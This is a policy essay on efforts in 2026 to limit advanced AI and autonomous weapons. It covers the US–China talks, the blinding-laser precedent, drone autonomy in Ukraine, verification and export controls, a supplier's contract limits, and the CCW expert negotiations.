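Calls for limits grew during 2026. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

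The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could become useful for verification, but American companies checking themselves would give Beijing little assurance.

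Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China publicly welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). He also cautioned that neither side should have illusions about their differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

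The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The incident channel is weaker than mutual notice, because a government would use it to report something that had already gone wrong and would not have to announce a training run before it starts. Sharing test methods could help the two countries write a testing rule later, but neither has promised to test anything. The two countries have not announced a cap, a pause, a declaration of chips or a right to inspect.

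Countries could still start work on verification before they agree on a limit. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley suggests that government agencies, AI companies and chipmakers do the same for compute, in much shorter rounds, by testing what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. The first exercises could be unofficial, or each country could run its own in parallel.

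## Do AI weapons meet the conditions under which use prohibitions have held?

A limit on large data centres would do little about a drone that finds its own targets, because the computer inside the drone can be smaller than a bank card. Campaigners want governments to prohibit such weapons instead. Since 2015 they and their critics have argued about whether the protocol on blinding lasers shows that a ban could work.

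### The argument over lasers

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, wrote its 2015 paper for the governments then beginning to discuss autonomous weapons. It found similar worries in the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: that the weapon would spread to terrorists and repressive regimes, that existing law did not clearly forbid it, and that a ban would hold back useful technology. It argued that the laser protocol had shown the last worry to be unfounded. Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons could change war far more than blinding lasers would have, and thought this made a ban more urgent.

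Law professor Rebecca Crootof drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own study of past bans with the one by Sean Watts and listed twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies understood what blinding lasers did and could use dazzlers instead. Autonomous weapons can work where no person could survive or react in time, and some armies already had them. Crootof compared them with crossbows and submarines, which governments tried and failed to ban.

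Human Rights Watch gives a good reason to want a ban, but the same reason makes armies less likely to accept one, because a government that expects autonomous weapons to transform war has more to lose by renouncing them. Crootof's list is less useful for judging narrower rules, because it treats autonomous weapons as a single class. She favoured regulation herself, ideally through a new framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

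*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concludes that campaigners copied a strategy that did not suit the new problem. Most people can imagine being blind, whereas autonomy is abstract and leaves no distinctive wound. The campaign also borrowed its main legal argument from the landmine ban, claiming that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. It is far less clear that this must be true of autonomous weapons, because software, unlike a mine, may learn to recognise civilians.

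Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also advised campaigners to ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and to press members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide by majority vote.

The dignity argument applies even if the machines become accurate. One objection is that artillery crews also kill people whom nobody picked out individually. Supporters can reply that an officer at least decided to fire at that place and time, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose both itself.

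The debate has since moved toward the first two recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Rosert and Sauer criticised, now wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Government experts agreed in September 2026 that using such weapons lawfully requires human control and judgement, but the convention still works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

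### What autonomy is worth in battle

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. The signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low. Manufacturers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

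In these attacks a person still picks the target. If the software did this too, one soldier could launch many drones at once, and drones could find targets in areas where no signal reaches. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already search for and select targets by itself.

Armies have partial substitutes for autonomy. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have used drones that unspool a thin glass cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it keeps a person in charge. Defence against missiles has no such substitute because a crew would be too slow, so since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically.

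Nobody outside the armies can say how much autonomous target selection adds to what guided drones already do. But armies at war think it is worth having, and officers' opinion of a weapon decides whether they will give it up. A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore fails the condition that blinding lasers met most easily, which is that armies see little value in the weapon. It also comes too late to be pre-emptive, because such weapons now exist, as Human Rights Watch predicted in 2015 when it wrote that they were "years, not decades, away".

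### Which weapons would the rule cover?

For years governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, a problem Crootof described in 2015. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group agreed on a final description in September 2026.

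The term "autonomous weapon" covers both a naval gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts infantry. Governments have therefore discussed a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others, but they have not agreed where to draw the line. In 2018 China proposed a ban so narrow that it would not have covered a drone with an off switch. It would have applied only to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn beyond what people expected.

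The description also leaves out systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, describes tens of thousands of Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran carried out with the help of AI targeting systems. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. One officer checking 1,000 targets around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Many officers share this work and choose some targets long in advance, but their approval can become a formality without making the weapon autonomous.

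Human control over weapons is hard to define. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may mean a person approving every shot or a commander deciding where and when to release a drone. The ban on gas needed no such interpretation, because it drew the line between using gas and using none.

### Software that changes after an inspection

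Suppose an army has a drone with a camera, a processor and a radio. Under one version of its software, the drone shows the pilot a possible target and waits for permission. Under another, it attacks without waiting. The drone looks the same with either version, and the two may differ by only one setting. An inspector who watched a test could confirm only how the drone behaved that day, because a technician could load the other version overnight.

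Inspectors would learn more from reading a drone's software, but no army would want a rival to read it, because the code shows what the drone recognises as a tank and therefore how to disguise one. An army also cannot keep its drones in one place under permanent monitoring, as the operators of a data centre can with their hardware. Vaynman and Volpe classed drones among the technologies that are hardest to inspect.

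Wreckage can sometimes show whether a person was controlling a drone when it struck. If a drone has a camera and a processor but cannot receive commands, no one was piloting it at the end, although someone might have given it a picture of the target before launch. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link. The manufacturer said that the Kargu-2 could not strike unless an operator pressed a button. The investigators did not establish whether any of the drones had chosen its own target. Anews observes that public information about more recent attacks often leaves the same doubt.

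A record of each attack could settle some of these disputes. Earlier drafts by the experts referred to traceability, meaning that investigators could reconstruct which choices the people and the machine had made, but the final version omits it. A government could still have altered the records of its own weapons, but including traceability would have given prosecutors and journalists specific records to request.

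### What rivals do and what they say

Russia and Ukraine have each made their drones more autonomous, partly because the other side jams them. Neither could safely stop on its own, and neither has much reason to trust a promise from the other that it could not verify. Both can retaliate in kind, but so far this ability has led them to copy each other rather than hold back, as it did with gas in 1915.

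The laser protocol drew some support from armies that expected to suffer most if the weapon spread. A ban on autonomous drones should draw similar support, since a cheap drone can destroy an expensive tank. In a 2015 open letter, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs" of the future. A ban on sales could plausibly keep blinding lasers away from terrorists because few companies would have made them, but armed groups can build drones from hobby parts. A government that gave up its own drones would therefore gain less protection in return.

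Stigma already affects how governments talk about AI weapons. Russia opposes new rules but says that human control is important for obeying the laws of war. The United States also praises control and human judgement in principle. On Richard Price's account of landmines, such statements are a sign that a norm exists even among states that reject a treaty. India's ambassador, however, told other governments in September that they should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

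The norm so far concerns the loss of human control much more than drones themselves. People film drones every day, but the loss of human control is hard to see, because a soldier killed by a drone has the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose him. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore usually have to rely on someone's account of what the weapon did, whereas landmine campaigners could photograph their evidence.

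### Chips and drone parts

If a use prohibition is weak, governments could try to control what goes into the weapons. This would be difficult because, as the 2015 open letter said, autonomous weapons need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a processor in the V2U from Nvidia's Jetson family, small computers for robots and smart cameras. The cheapest kit in the current series costs about $250, less than a hundredth of the price of an H100. An army would need hundreds of them to match the computing power of the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone hold without monitoring. American rules forbid sales of these processors to Russia, but Russian manufacturers can buy them through other countries.

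Drones need little compute because they run already trained models on a narrow task. Recognising a vehicle takes far less computation than answering questions about chemistry, and a developer can train a model to do it on a few ordinary servers. Controls on frontier training would be more likely to affect the systems that sift intelligence and propose targets, which run in data centres and may use the most capable models.

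Drone parts are easier to control in one respect, because China makes most of the world's small motors, batteries and cameras, and its export rules can raise prices and delay production elsewhere. But China was acting for its own purposes when it tightened its rules on drone engines and autopilots in October 2026, and Ukraine and others have been building their own supply for years. The parts also go into drones that spray crops and film weddings. Export controls may slow a particular army, much as the missile regime slowed Argentina, but they cannot restrict autonomous drones without also restricting piloted ones, because both use the same parts.

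### Rules that ask for less

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. It would restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", which are things that are always military, such as tanks and warships. A house, by contrast, becomes a lawful target only when soldiers use it, and judging that takes knowledge of the situation.

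A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still restrict armies, since much of the drone fighting in Ukraine is hunting infantry. But armies could keep piloted drones, including those controlled by cable, and automatic missile defences. States would dispute whether the ban covered an autonomous drone that attacks a truck full of soldiers. A manufacturer could also train a drone to recognise people and call it an anti-truck weapon, as the American army called its blinding laser a weapon against gunsights.

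Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules on the physical features of a weapon, which an observer can check without reading its code. A limit on flying time is one possibility:

reach = speed × time in the air

A drone that flies at 100 km per hour for 30 minutes could strike anywhere within 50 km of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 km². Limiting its flight to 10 minutes would reduce the range to 17 km and the area by eight-ninths, to about 870 km², so the commander would have a better idea of who is inside it. But a limit on flight time would also apply to piloted drones, since they look the same as autonomous ones, so armies would lose capabilities the rule wasn't meant to restrict. They could also easily replace a drone's battery with a larger one.

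Rules can instead cover behaviour that others can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should act when they met at sea, because each wanted to avoid an accidental battle. A similar agreement could forbid unmanned ships from coming within a set distance of another navy's vessels, or require them to signal that no crew is on board. A radar operator could see a violation whether a person or a program was steering. Such rules suit peacetime encounters between rivals but would do little to protect soldiers in combat.

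The simplest line to draw is at the decision to launch nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not joined either. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order after an attack had killed the country's leaders, though officers in a bunker reportedly still had a role.

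The Biden–Xi statement includes no inspections, and outsiders cannot see how a launch order is made. But each country gives up little by following it. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate after a surprise attack, so it does not need a machine that decides within minutes. Both governments also have good reason to fear a false alarm. The statement does not address the harder question of how much AI they will allow in the systems that warn a president of an attack.

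| Condition | Ban on all autonomous weapons | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human decision on nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensable weapon | Low: jamming and missile defence make autonomy valuable | Medium: piloted drones can replace many of them | High: submarines can retaliate later |
| Simple line | Low: covers defensive guns as well as hunting drones | Medium: disputes over vehicles with people inside | High, except for warning systems |
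| Visible breaches | Low: the difference is software | Low: wreckage seldom shows what the drone was seeking | Low: launch systems are secret |
| Reciprocity | Low: rivals copy each other | Low: no rival has accepted it | Medium: China and America agree, Russia has not |
| Stigma | Medium: most governments endorse human control | Medium: the idea is easier to explain | High: no government defends launch by machine |

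### Limits in a supplier's contract

AI companies can also set conditions on how militaries use their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in late February it refused to drop them. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings were split between the company and the government.

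The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence. He did not argue that they were wrong in principle, and a limit justified only by unreliability would lapse once the models improved. The Pentagon held that elected governments and their laws should decide how armies fight. Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons would agree that a private company is an odd choice to set them.

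Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract also protected against autonomous weapons, although the protection relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. AI companies have nothing like the missile regime's "no undercut" rule, so a customer as large as the Pentagon can look for a supplier with looser terms. A supplier also can't enforce its conditions unless it can see how the customer uses the model, which is difficult on a secret military network. The small programs inside drones don't need a supplier like Anthropic.

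### What the experts agreed in September 2026

According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons renewed their expert group in November 2023. They asked it to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to other governments the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of that meeting.

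The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that the laws of war apply to it. They require control and human judgement so that armies can obey those laws, list ways to reduce risks over the weapon's life, and include measures on responsibility and accountability. Italy's delegate said people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control might mean no more than limits programmed in beforehand, so the wording leaves governments considerable freedom in how they interpret the requirement.

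Several delegations named material that had been cut from the report in the final week. Brazil regretted the removal of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and of clear language on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of the ethical considerations. France wanted more work on when armies must review the legality of a weapon they have modified, and on how far a weapon may change its own mission settings. That question matters more for software than for any weapon the convention has covered before. Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations".

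Governments at the same meeting read the report differently. Russia saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. The United States wanted the experts to spend several more years working out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about each country's practice. China asked only for a next mandate that everybody could accept. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa wanted negotiations to begin. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that have the most capable weapons.

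### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew during the year. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text in August, and more than 95 that supported a treaty by November. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The same committee had passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023 with 164 votes, but that text requested little more than a report, so the October vote was an advance. In 2025 the count was 156, and the United States, which had earlier voted in favour, joined Russia in voting against.

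The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the plan. On the last night the "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included a request that governments "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

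Løvold, who wants a treaty, holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. According to Antena 3's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms producers that opposed binding rules.

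Military power does not fully explain the division. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. China, Iran and Ukraine were open to a protocol. Ukraine relies on drones more than almost any other country, but it may have expected that a protocol would not restrict its current weapons. Governments also risk little by welcoming a treaty that they expect Russia to block.

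The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form. Because they too decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding instrument. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement remained possible. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to seek it elsewhere, as those that wanted to ban landmines did in 1996. Stop Killer Robots had already suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations that no single country can veto.
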